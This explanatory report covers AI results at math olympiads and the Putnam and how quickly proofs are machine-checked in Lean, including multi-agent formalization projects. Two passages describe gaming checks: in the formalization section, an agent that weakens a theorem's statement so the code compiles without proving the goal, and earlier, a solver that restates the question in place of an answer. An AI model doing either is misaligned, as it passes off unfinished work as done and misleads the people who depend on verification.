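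*A Brief Perspective from an IMO Coordinator* criticizes company representatives for walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to evaluate AI scripts on the spot. Proper marking involves confidential marking schemes, input from team leaders and discussion among the markers to keep scores consistent. There were also no formal rules for AI participation. These are fair objections to the word "official", but they do not cast much doubt on the scores, because Epoch AI's reviewer went through both companies' published proofs and found no logical gap in the five solutions.

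Harmonic and ByteDance produced Lean proofs. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, proved the same five problems that the prose systems had solved. Its proofs were public by 28 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, but that date does not establish whether Aristotle would have finished within contest hours. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* mentions the proofs among that year's AI entries. ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four problems in Lean during the contest and a fifth afterward.

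Harmonic's Aristotle has one component that reasons informally and breaks a problem into smaller claims, and another that searches for Lean proofs of those claims. AlphaProof had no informal component, so its silver is stronger evidence for pure formal search than Aristotle's tie with OpenAI.

Prose systems all worked from the official text. There was no common Lean version of the exam, so Harmonic and ByteDance each wrote their own formal statements. Most olympiad problems ask for an answer, and whoever writes the formal statement has to decide whether to include the answer.

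Including the answer in a formal statement can make a problem much easier, as the third problem of 2025 shows. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c times n for any function f that satisfies a certain divisibility condition. A prose system has to discover that c is 4. A formal statement can leave a blank for the answer, as DeepMind's did in 2024, or include it, so that the system has to prove that the smallest c is 4. Knowing the number is a strong hint, because the solution depends on showing that the values of f are powers of 2. Four of the five problems that Aristotle solved require finding an answer, and Harmonic's launch video appeared to show a file with the answer already in place. If so, Aristotle faced an easier version of the exam than either the prose systems or AlphaProof did in their contests.

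If a formal problem statement leaves the answer blank, a solver could fill it with a restatement of the question, such as "the smallest c with this property", and then prove a theorem that is true but useless. Someone has to check that what the solver wrote answers the question, so even a formal contest entry needs a little human judgment, though far less than a prose proof does.

Epoch AI thought the 2025 problems happened to be a poor test. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal". A typical paper has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 the first five were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Only one other paper since 2000 has had as many problems rated 25 or below.

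The hardest problem that AlphaProof, a formal system, solved in 2024 had a difficulty rating of 40. The 2025 paper had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so solving its five easier problems could not show that a system had matched AlphaProof. The higher totals of the prose systems and Harmonic therefore do not mean that they could solve harder problems. Scores clearly improved from 2024 to 2025, but AlphaProof had still solved a harder problem than any 2025 system.

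The reviewer did consider the reliability of the prose results an achievement. Each company submitted one answer per problem, without a tool like Lean's kernel to check the proof first.

Public models were close behind the laboratories' experimental ones. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* reports that taking the best of 32 solutions from each of three public models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, gave accuracies between 21% and 38%. When the same models checked and repaired each solution in a loop, each solved five of the six problems. GPT-5 came out after the contest, so its result is weaker evidence than the other two. Most of the improvement came from checking and repair, and Lean does the checking automatically.

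Both kinds of system had trouble with combinatorics. No system solved the sixth problem, which was combinatorics, and even the first, an easy combinatorics question with a geometric element, took the prose models more work than it takes people. People solve it by noticing that removing a line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller copy of the same problem. Google's and OpenAI's models needed paragraphs of algebra for that step, apparently because they had nothing like a picture to work from. Lean can't be the whole reason for AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics, since models working in prose were weak there too.

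### Putnam, December 2025: eight of twelve in the exam

The Putnam is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with two sessions of six problems each. On 6 December 2025 an official proctor sent the problems to the startup Axiom as each session began, and Axiom gave them to its Lean prover, AxiomProver. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that AxiomProver had proved eight of the twelve by the end of the exam. It proved the other four over the following days.

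These proofs did not need a human grader. Axiom published them with instructions for running SafeVerify, a tool that checks whether a file proves the intended statement without adding assumptions. Zhao (2026) brought the proofs to the Lean community's attention in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*.

Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* also gives figures for each problem. An asterisk marks a proof that came after the exam.

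| Problem | Minutes | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 110 | 652 |
| A2 | 185 | 556 |
| A3 | 165 | 1,333 |
| A4 | 107 | 960 |
| A5* | 518 | 2,054 |
| A6* | 259 | 588 |
| B1 | 270 | 1,386 |
| B2 | 65 | 417 |
| B3 | 43 | 340 |
| B4* | 112 | 1,061 |
| B5 | 354 | 1,495 |
| B6* | 494 | 1,019 |

AxiomProver finished B1 and B5 before the end of a three-hour session, but the table lists 270 and 354 minutes for them. These figures cannot be clock time and probably add up work that ran in parallel. B4 took only 112 minutes but was solved late, perhaps because its figure leaves out earlier failed attempts. The table is therefore a decent guide to which problems took the most work, but a poor one to when each was solved.

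Axiom's commentary is more useful for studying the lag, because its mathematicians also tried several of the problems by hand and compared their work with the prover's. In A5, both cut a sequence at its largest or smallest element and treated the two parts separately. The argument takes a couple of paragraphs in prose, but the Lean proof took 2,054 lines, the longest of the set, and wasn't finished when the exam ended. There was a smaller gap of the same kind in calculus, where a simple fact about positivity in B2 took more than 60 lines of Lean.

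On other problems, the prover did better than people. Nearly everyone at the company failed to solve A6, a question about which powers of 2 divide an expression built from a sequence. One mathematician recognized the right theory but still could not finish. AxiomProver solved it by what its makers call brute force, including a clumsy way of differentiating a power series that no person would choose. It also surprised them by solving A3, a combinatorial game, and B1, a geometry problem, although it has no geometry engine. They attribute the A3 solution partly to luck, because the game's winning strategy is very simple.

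Outside graders do not seem to have scored a prose system's same-day attempt at this exam, so it is unclear which kind of system was ahead in December 2025. The result does show that a formal system could now take on an unfamiliar exam in close to real time. In 2024, DeepMind's formal system had needed up to three days for a single problem.

### IMO 2026: perfect scores in both forms

The 2026 olympiad, held in Shanghai, ended on 20 July. By 17 July, Axiom had posted Lean proofs of all six problems, worth the full 42 points, in the public repository AxiomMath/IMO2026.

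AxiomProver could by then write its own formal statements. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (May 2026), researchers give it a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and develops a proof. That removes one of the main reservations about AlphaProof's silver. It also means that the prover must translate the problem accurately, but this is a small worry for an olympiad because the problems are short and thousands of people understand them.

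The prose results came out a few days later. Chen (2026) reported on 22 July in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu), had scored a perfect 42. The model was the lightest of three in its family. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, at about the same time. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) credited the two companies with the first perfect scores by AI.

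The arrangements seem to have been more orderly than in 2025. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to submit their solutions within a set period. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human intervention and the solutions went to the olympiad's organizers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

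Several other models could apparently do the same. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the six problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom, and reported that all four scored 42. This is weaker evidence than the graded results. Evan Chen's *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026), which contain full solutions, are dated 17 July, so a model with internet access could have looked up the answers soon after the exam.

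### The order across the contests

| Contest | System | Form | Result | Formal statements | Time | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | Formal | 28 of 42 | People | Up to 3 days a problem | Gowers and Myers |
| IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | Prose | 35 of 42 | None needed | Contest hours | IMO coordinators |
| IMO 2025 | OpenAI model | Prose | 35 of 42 | None needed | Contest hours | Three former medalists |
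| IMO 2025 | Aristotle | Formal | 5 of 6 problems | Harmonic | Public within 9 days of OpenAI's result | Lean |
| IMO 2025 | Seed-Prover | Formal | 4 of 6 problems, a fifth later | ByteDance | During and after the contest | Lean |
| Putnam 2025 | AxiomProver | Formal | 8 of 12 problems, then all 12 | Not stated | Exam day, then some days more | Lean |
| IMO 2026 | AxiomProver | Formal | 42 of 42 | AxiomProver | Public by 17 July | Lean |
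| IMO 2026 | dots-note-3.0 | Prose | 42 of 42 | None needed | Set deadline | IMO organizers |
| IMO 2026 | Celia | Prose | 42 of 42 | None needed | Set deadline | IMO organizers |

Neither kind of system was consistently first. Formal systems reached 28 points a year before any prose system had a published score that high. Prose systems reached 35 first, by at most nine days. Axiom's perfect score in Lean was public five days before news outlets reported RedNote's perfect score in prose.

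The gaps of a few days probably mean nothing. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to an olympiad board member's request to hold its announcement until after the award ceremony. If the companies in Shanghai waited for a similar reason, RedNote may have had its solutions as early as Axiom did.

The size of the formal lead of 2024 depends on the rules. If an entrant must start from the official text and finish within contest hours, AlphaProof fails on both counts, and prose systems were first to both 28 and 35 points, on the same day in July 2025. For a mathematician who wanted a proof and could wait three days, the formal lead lasted most of the year before that, because only the formal system could produce one.

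On either reading, prose systems did not gain the long lead that the prose-first view predicts. The 2025 results are also a problem for Szegedy's original argument, because two laboratories reached gold without any formal step in their proofs.

Both kinds of system have reached the maximum, so future olympiads will add little to the measurement of the lag by date. The systems can still be compared on cost and speed. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cline, puts the price of a gold-medal run at 12 cents.

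## How long it takes to turn a written proof into a machine-checked one

An olympiad solution fills a page or two, but a research proof can fill hundreds and rest on decades of earlier papers. Until recently, formalizing a research proof took a team years. During 2026 the time fell to weeks and then, for some papers, to a day or two. These reported times may understate the work involved, because they sometimes exclude a lot of earlier work by people and don't always include failed attempts.

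### From a paper to Lean code

Scott Armstrong has published his procedure for formalizing papers with coding agents, including the prompts he uses. He recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both. He puts the written mathematics in a folder and asks one strong model, the orchestrator, to manage the other agents.

One of his projects was to formalize the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits the size of the set of points where a three-dimensional fluid flow can break down. The theorem has several published proofs, so the orchestrator has one agent pick the easiest to formalize and another check the choice. A short proof that relies on a theory missing from Mathlib can take more work to formalize than a long one built from basic facts.

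It also helps to prove no more than the argument needs. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The known proof relies on several famous theorems, which Claude proved only in the special cases the argument uses, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

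Next, an agent writes a detailed outline of the chosen proof, usually called a blueprint. Armstrong skips this step when he already has a decent paper to follow. The orchestrator then builds a dependency graph, which shows which statements depend on which others.

A toy project shows how this looks in Lean. The goal is to prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n, and the proof handles even and odd n separately:

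```lean
theorem even_case (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry

theorem odd_case (n : ℤ) (h : ¬ Even n) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  sorry

theorem goal (n : ℤ) : Even (n * (n + 1)) := by
  by_cases h : Even n
  · exact even_case n h
  · exact odd_case n h
```

The symbol `¬` means "not". `by_cases` splits the last proof into two cases, and the final two lines prove them using the earlier theorems. The file already compiles, with warnings about the two missing proofs, so one agent can now work on `even_case` while another works on `odd_case`.

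Armstrong then freezes the key statements. Otherwise, an agent stuck on `odd_case` could change its conclusion to `Even (2 * n * (n + 1))`, which is trivially true because of the factor of 2. The changed theorem would compile, but `goal` would no longer follow from it, and the agent might then weaken `goal` too. If the statement is frozen, the agent has to prove it or report that it can't.

Armstrong allows up to four copies of Claude Sonnet and eight of GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, to write the proofs. The orchestrator can replace two of the Lunas with a stronger model for a particularly hard piece of code. Sonnet also does the audits, which are most useful for catching definitions with the wrong meaning.

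The Fermat agents used a similar method. Before starting on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true as written, which caught several false statements early. Agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement in the graph, and any work that depends on it is lost.

Claude's first attempts at Fermat failed. According to Anthropic's announcement, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. Prove2Me keeps the dependency graph in one shared place, so an agent that has forgotten earlier work can look up what to prove next. It also stores theorem statements and proofs in separate files, so changing a proof doesn't force Lean to recompile everything that cites the theorem. Each statement also has a description in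 ordinary language, so agents can find existing results instead of proving them again.

### Proofs that people already had

Most of the large projects so far formalized theorems that mathematicians already accepted.

| Theorem | Finished | Time with AI | People's part | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong prime number theorem | September 2025 | 3 weeks, after 18 months of work by people | Wrote a detailed blueprint and revised it when the agent got stuck | About 25,000 |
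| Sphere packing in dimension 8 | February 2026 | Under 4 months after Math, Inc. joined | Almost two years of planning | About 200,000 after tidying |
| Four theorems used in classifying finite simple groups | August 2026 | 22 January to 2 August | Decided doubtful points | 994,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | August 2026 | 11 days | Wrote the one-line goal and commented on priorities | 13 million |
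| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | By 4 October 2026 | About 48 hours | Chose sources and instructed the agents | 414,000 |
| Escauriaza–Seregin–Šverák and related theorems on fluid flow | By 4 October 2026 | About 48 hours | Same | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on diffusion | By 4 October 2026 | About 36 hours | Same | 270,000 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October 2026 | 24 days | Directed dozens of agents | 43.1 million |

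The strong prime number theorem estimates how many primes there are below a given number, with a tighter bound on the error than the ordinary version. Math, Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had finished the formalization in three weeks, but with a lot of human help. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of the Lean community's online discussions, a member of the team explained that when Gauss struggled with a result, people rewrote the statement and proof in the blueprint. Another participant had noticed that many of the lemmas were very basic. The team agreed that its blueprint was denser than those of other projects, but said Gauss improved over time and could fill larger gaps near the final theorem.

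A year later, the people running Claude's Fermat project did much less. They wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from the goal, and they guided Claude only with occasional remarks, such as a request to finish one theorem soon. Claude did draw on earlier human work, adapting 106 files from Kevin Buzzard's Fermat project and an older one, but these are a small part of a proof with 29,511 theorems. Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The 11 days seem to run from the launch on the new platform and leave out the failed attempts, which supplied about 7% of the final code, not counting boilerplate.

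The agents were bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur would take one to three weeks, but they finished it that evening. They also estimated that a theorem by Kenneth Ribet would take several months, but they proved the case they needed within the 11 days. These estimates look like ones a human team might have made, so an agent's forecast is a poor basis for judging how long a formalization will take.

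The largest project in the table is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite systems of symmetry. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof is roughly 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom gave its agents a starting blueprint with 108 milestones, drawn from 139 papers and books. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, displays this blueprint as an interactive map. The agents worked through the blueprint in about 380 smaller tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report.

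Another team, from Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick, had been working toward the same theorem since January. By August its system, FormaTheoria, had formalized four of the theorems that the classification needs (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). At the start of September, one of the researchers said that a complete formalization was still a huge distance away. Axiom announced one less than eight weeks later. The two teams had different resources, so comparing their times doesn't cleanly measure how fast the models improved, but the researcher's remark shows how quickly expert expectations went out of date.

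The table lists only successes, so it probably makes formalization look more reliable than it is. A team whose agents got stuck after a month would have little reason to announce it. Armstrong's projects are better evidence about reliability, because he describes several that he and his collaborators finished in the same two or three weeks.

### How fast people formalize

An old rule of thumb, usually credited to the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk, is that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about a 40-hour week. At that rate, Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper would take 5,800 hours, almost three years of full-time work. Armstrong's agents took about 36 hours, or 15 minutes a page.

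Part of that gain comes from running agents in parallel. If 12 agents, the most Armstrong's setup allows, worked the whole time, they used 432 agent-hours, or about three per page. That is still 13 times faster than the human rate, and a page of a research paper is usually harder to formalize than a page of a textbook.

The same arithmetic gives 600,000 hours for the classification of finite simple groups, or 300 people working for a year. Even if all 31 people Axiom credits had worked eight hours on each of the 24 days, they would have spent about 6,000 hours, or 24 minutes a page. So the human effort per page fell about a hundredfold.

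Lines of code are another common measure. According to a research paper described by Vozpopuli, a Spanish news outlet, an experienced person writes an estimated 150 to 250 lines of Lean a day. The paper's AI system wrote about 19,000 lines in roughly 80 hours. At the estimated rate, a person would need 76 to 127 working days, or 600 to 1,000 hours, so the system was about 8 to 13 times faster.

Line counts make AI systems look more productive than they are, though. AI-written proofs are often much longer than necessary, as Math, Inc. found when it cut its sphere-packing code by more than half. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines in the Fermat proof are automatically generated boilerplate, and Anthropic acknowledges that Mathlib would not accept the code in its present form. People who write for Mathlib write code more slowly partly because they make it usable by others, which the AI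 projects mostly did not do.

A team of 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, an early step in the classification of finite simple groups. FormaTheoria formalized that theorem and three later ones in about six months.

The change has also reached mathematicians who work on less famous results. Taylor recalls that in February 2026 formalizing a paper with AI was far from trivial and the code was very poor. He and a collaborator still had two joint papers in Lean within a month. Lukas Liehr, who had no experience with Lean before March, became fluent within weeks and had produced several million lines by November.

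### Proofs that AI had just found

The proof of a famous theorem is in one respect easier to formalize than one an AI system has just written, because people have spent years finding mistakes in the famous proof and improving its explanation. A formal version matters most for the new proofs, which have had no such scrutiny.

The best-documented case is the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its agents reached their solution on 5 September 2026, about 88 hours after it launched the first of them. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

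Formalization therefore added 17 ÷ 88, or about 19%, to the time. Of the 105 hours in total, 16% went to Lean. OpenAI published both versions on 8 September, so other mathematicians never had a period in which they had only the prose. (Whether the two versions match is a separate question.)

The 19% figure depends on what counts as time spent finding the proof. OpenAI first spread its agents over all the open Millennium Prize problems and several others. It moved most of its effort to Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. If those agents started at the beginning, the concentrated work on Navier–Stokes took about 38 hours, and formalization added 45% to that. But other agents had been working on Navier–Stokes since the start, so 45% is probably too high.

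The formalization probably added proportionally much less computing than time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once, which comes to 880,000 agent-hours if they ran for all 88 hours. If the formalization had used 1,000 agents, a number chosen only for illustration, its 17 hours would have added 17,000 agent-hours, or about 2%. OpenAI also used GPT-6 Astra for the Lean work, a weaker model than the unreleased one that found the proof, so writing the formal version did not require the company's best model.

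Token counts suggest the same thing. Solving Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion output tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, while formalizing all of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, finding the Navier–Stokes proof would have cost $6.5 million and formalizing Fermat $300,000. These comparisons are rough because neither project used that model for all its work, but cost is unlikely to stop a large laboratory from formalizing an important result.

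A rival team, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked for about a year on a version of the Euler problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reports that they solved it on 15 August with AI help and verified the proof in Lean. Buckmaster announced the result on 8 September, so the formalization took at most 24 days and perhaps far less. According to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a 9 September post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lean played a major role in both teams' work.

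New papers written by people can now be formalized almost as quickly. In September 2026 Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol posted a paper showing that a smoother kind of outside force could not produce the same breakdown as in OpenAI's solution. Armstrong had formalized it by 4 October. The formal version ran to 87,000 lines and took one to two days of work. Two of his own papers were also fully formalized before he posted them.

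For the Riemann hypothesis, the machine-checked proof came first. This conjecture from 1859 says that all the important zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude, written only in Lean. It has 17 million lines, which is likely more than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

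*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's accompanying note dates the work from 6 October to 16 November. Those 41 days cover both the discovery and the formalization, so there is no separate formalization time to report. Alpöge and Claude drafted a prose version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Mathematicians now know whether the hypothesis is true, but they are still waiting for a prose proof that would help them understand why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, describes a spectrum with proofs that people can read at one extreme and proofs written only in Lean at the other, and puts this one at the Lean extreme.

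Outsiders needed very little time to check the finished code. Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files on the day of the release, and one independent kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Lean community blog certified the result the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By comparison, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, reviewers found a serious gap after two months, and the corrected proof appeared in May 1995. If formalization takes 17 hours and replaces months of refereeing, readers can trust a machine-checked proof long before they could have had the same confidence in a prose proof.

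The delay is harder to define when an AI system or a mathematician writes prose and Lean together, because there is no separate formalization stage to time. Anthropic says that many of Claude's recent results have had formal versions in progress alongside the proofs, and that Claude appears to use partial Lean proofs to test its ideas, much as it would use a numerical simulation. Taylor works in a similar way. A long paper on differential equations often divides into five or six separate parts, and he formalizes each part as he goes so that he can take bigger risks with the next.

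### What still slows the work

Mistakes in published proofs cause some of the hardest delays. Most of the mistakes Axiom found were minor, such as typographical errors and missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record needed more attention. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom's team worked with two experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that filled the gap. A human reader could trust that experts would find a repair and carry on reading, but in Lean the final theorem doesn't count as proved until someone makes the repair.

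Sources can also disagree. FormaTheoria had to reconcile conflicting definitions in two classic works before it could combine their results. It works directly from scattered papers, so the number it will need can't be known in advance. It refers doubtful points to people.

The structure of a proof limits how much time extra agents can save. FormaTheoria's network has 30,298 statements, and the longest chain, in which each statement depends on the one before, has 458 levels. If each statement took an hour, a single agent would need almost three and a half years for the whole network. Unlimited agents would still need 458 hours, or 19 days, if they finished each level before starting the next.

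Freezing statements gets around much of this limit. Agents can prove a theorem at the top of the chain while the theorems below it still have `sorry` in place of proofs, as in the toy project above, but they still have to write the definitions in order. In practice, FormaTheoria gained a factor of 4.2 from parallel work.

Hardware matters more than it used to. Armstrong warns that one or two large Lean projects can overwhelm a server with many processors, because a dozen agents may be compiling at once. In a small Anthropic experiment, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize a theorem about writing odd numbers as sums of three primes. So a well-organized project with modest resources can do serious work, but it can't run dozens of agents for weeks as Anthropic and Axiom did.

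People are another bottleneck, because someone has to decide that a result is worth formalizing, set up the project and read the main statements. By November, more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community had formalized papers, up from almost none in February, but most mathematicians had not. For the average paper, the wait for someone to start is now probably much longer than the formalization itself.

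### Signs that the delay is growing or vanishing

Formalization can take fewer hours and still add a larger percentage to the time spent finding a proof. If a future model found a proof like the Navier–Stokes one in 9 hours instead of 88, and formalization took 9 hours instead of 17, a mathematician would wait eight hours less for the checked version once the proof was found, but the added time would rise from 19% to 100%. The hours matter more to anyone who wants to use a result, while the percentage matters more to a laboratory deciding whether to formalize everything it produces, because it determines how quickly a backlog builds up.

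The announced projects can't show whether the delay is disappearing, because each involved a different theorem, team and budget. Repeating the formalization of the same papers would separate the effect of better models from that of easier projects. Someone could formalize a fixed set of papers, including Armstrong and Vicol's, every few months with the same number of agents, and count the hours, tokens and human interventions. If all three kept falling, including in fields that Mathlib covers poorly, that would be good evidence that the delay was disappearing.

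It would also help to know how often laboratories release a formal proof on the same day as the prose, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes. If they did so routinely, the delay would hardly matter to anyone outside them. It would matter even less if more proofs were written in Lean from the start, as the Riemann proof was.

The clearest sign of a growing delay would be an important AI proof that stayed unformalized for months while a capable team was trying to formalize it. This would be more worrying if the cause were the proof's length rather than an error that needed repair. The Riemann proof is some evidence against this kind of delay, because Claude wrote 17 million lines of Lean for an argument that filled 250,000 pages in prose.

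## How much AI mathematics has been checked by machine

Armstrong, Anthropic and Axiom picked the theorems they formalized, so their speed records are a poor guide to the AI results that nobody has formalized. Measuring those results requires a large batch published whether or not the Lean proofs were ready, such as the one OpenAI released on 6 October 2026.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The batch consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer reviewed it four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that it describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The 63% comes to about 234 problems, or 6% of those posed.

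OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs to the "many" it had already posted. Published counts of those proofs disagree. Two days after the release, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news report, reported Lean proofs for 162 of the 722 manuscripts. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. In mid-November, Kevin Buzzard wrote in a post on his Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. He counted 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

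Much of the disagreement comes from the two possible denominators, papers and problems.

| Figure | Date | As papers | As problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 (Actu Alt Plus) | 8 October | 22% of 722 | 44% of 372 |
| 42% (Leech and colleagues) | 10 October | 303 papers | 156 problems |
| About 45% with some code (Xena) | 12 November | 325 papers | Not applicable |
| 290 theorems with code (Xena) | 12 November | 40% of 722 | At most 78% of 372 |
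| The 252 whose code states the main theorem | 12 November | 35% of 722 | At most 68% of 372 |

The two October figures nearly match if both count problems. The French report probably gives a count of problems as a count of manuscripts, an easy mistake because the release has about two manuscripts per problem. Buzzard's figures are higher partly because he included code that covers only part of a paper, and perhaps because OpenAI had added more by then.

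In November, about a third of the papers had their main theorem stated in Lean. The share of the 372 problems with a theorem stated in Lean was higher, at 44% in October and perhaps as much as 68% in November. The 68% is correct only if each of the 252 theorems concerns a different problem, so the true share is probably lower.

A quick count of machine-checked papers would wrongly include Paper 194. It proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the file did more. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were finished and included what it had.

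Coverage also varies by field. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) examined the release's 121 problems in theoretical computer science and found that 99 of them (82%) had a full Lean proof. The team's own system, built on open-weight DeepSeek models, then completed the proofs for three of the other 22, one of which took about a hundred auxiliary claims. At least some of the missing proofs were therefore within reach of weaker models than OpenAI's. The three successes don't give a success rate, because the team chose which cases to present.

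A count of papers also treats all papers as equally important. The release's best-known result, which rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they could lie, runs to 199 pages and has a Lean proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed those two results when Leech and colleagues wrote. Formalizing only the 62 pages would show that the paper's conclusion follows from the two results, but not that the two results are true.

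### The three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code.

The kernel would have rejected a step that the wrong sign made false. But the episode is very weak evidence about how much more reliable the formalized papers are, because all three withdrawals come from one mistake. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so a mistake placed at random would more likely than not be in one of them.

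Leech and colleagues counted 14 other papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for frontier mathematics. The papers without Lean code may well contain more errors than those with it, since an agent will have trouble formalizing an incorrect proof. It may also be that OpenAI had not yet tried to formalize them.

Human referees could check the rest, but slowly. First Proof, the project behind the ten research problems posted in February 2026, ran a second round in June. Its organizers paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading proofs by four AI systems, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, called the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three people on each.

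The roughly 400 OpenAI papers without Lean code would need about 800 reviews at two per paper, or about 20 days of work for the same thirty people. This estimate is surely too low, because First Proof chose problems with short proofs.

### Searches that run in Lean from the start

A system that searches for proofs in Lean has no backlog of unchecked results, because every result it announces comes with a formal proof. Such systems are limited instead by how many problems they can solve.

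Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent, on 353 statements drawn from problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. It resolved nine of the Erdős statements and 44 of the sequence conjectures.

The agent described in *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) keeps a shared collection of proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but have gaps marked `sorry`. A copy of Gemini rewrites one sketch over many turns, using Lean's error messages. It can pass individual gaps to AlphaProof, and the system stores AlphaProof's answers for other copies to use.

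Lean cannot score a half-finished proof, so a cheaper model ranks the sketches by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system turns these rankings into chess-style ratings and picks highly rated sketches more often to rewrite next. The search ends when a sketch has no `sorry` left and passes a final check. The agent can also disprove a conjecture, because the formal statement equates the conjecture with a truth value, which the agent can set to "true" or "false" before proving the equivalence.

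The developers told Adamczewski that solved sequence conjectures cost roughly $10 each on average, and that the hardest few cost about $50 each. People reviewed all 44 and found no mistranslated statements.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) traces the nine Erdős statements to seven problems, of which the agent clearly resolved four. (Thomas Bloom runs the website that collects Erdős's problems.) The answer to a fifth depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, and the claim is still open on a third. For the other two, the agent settled only some parts or a variant.

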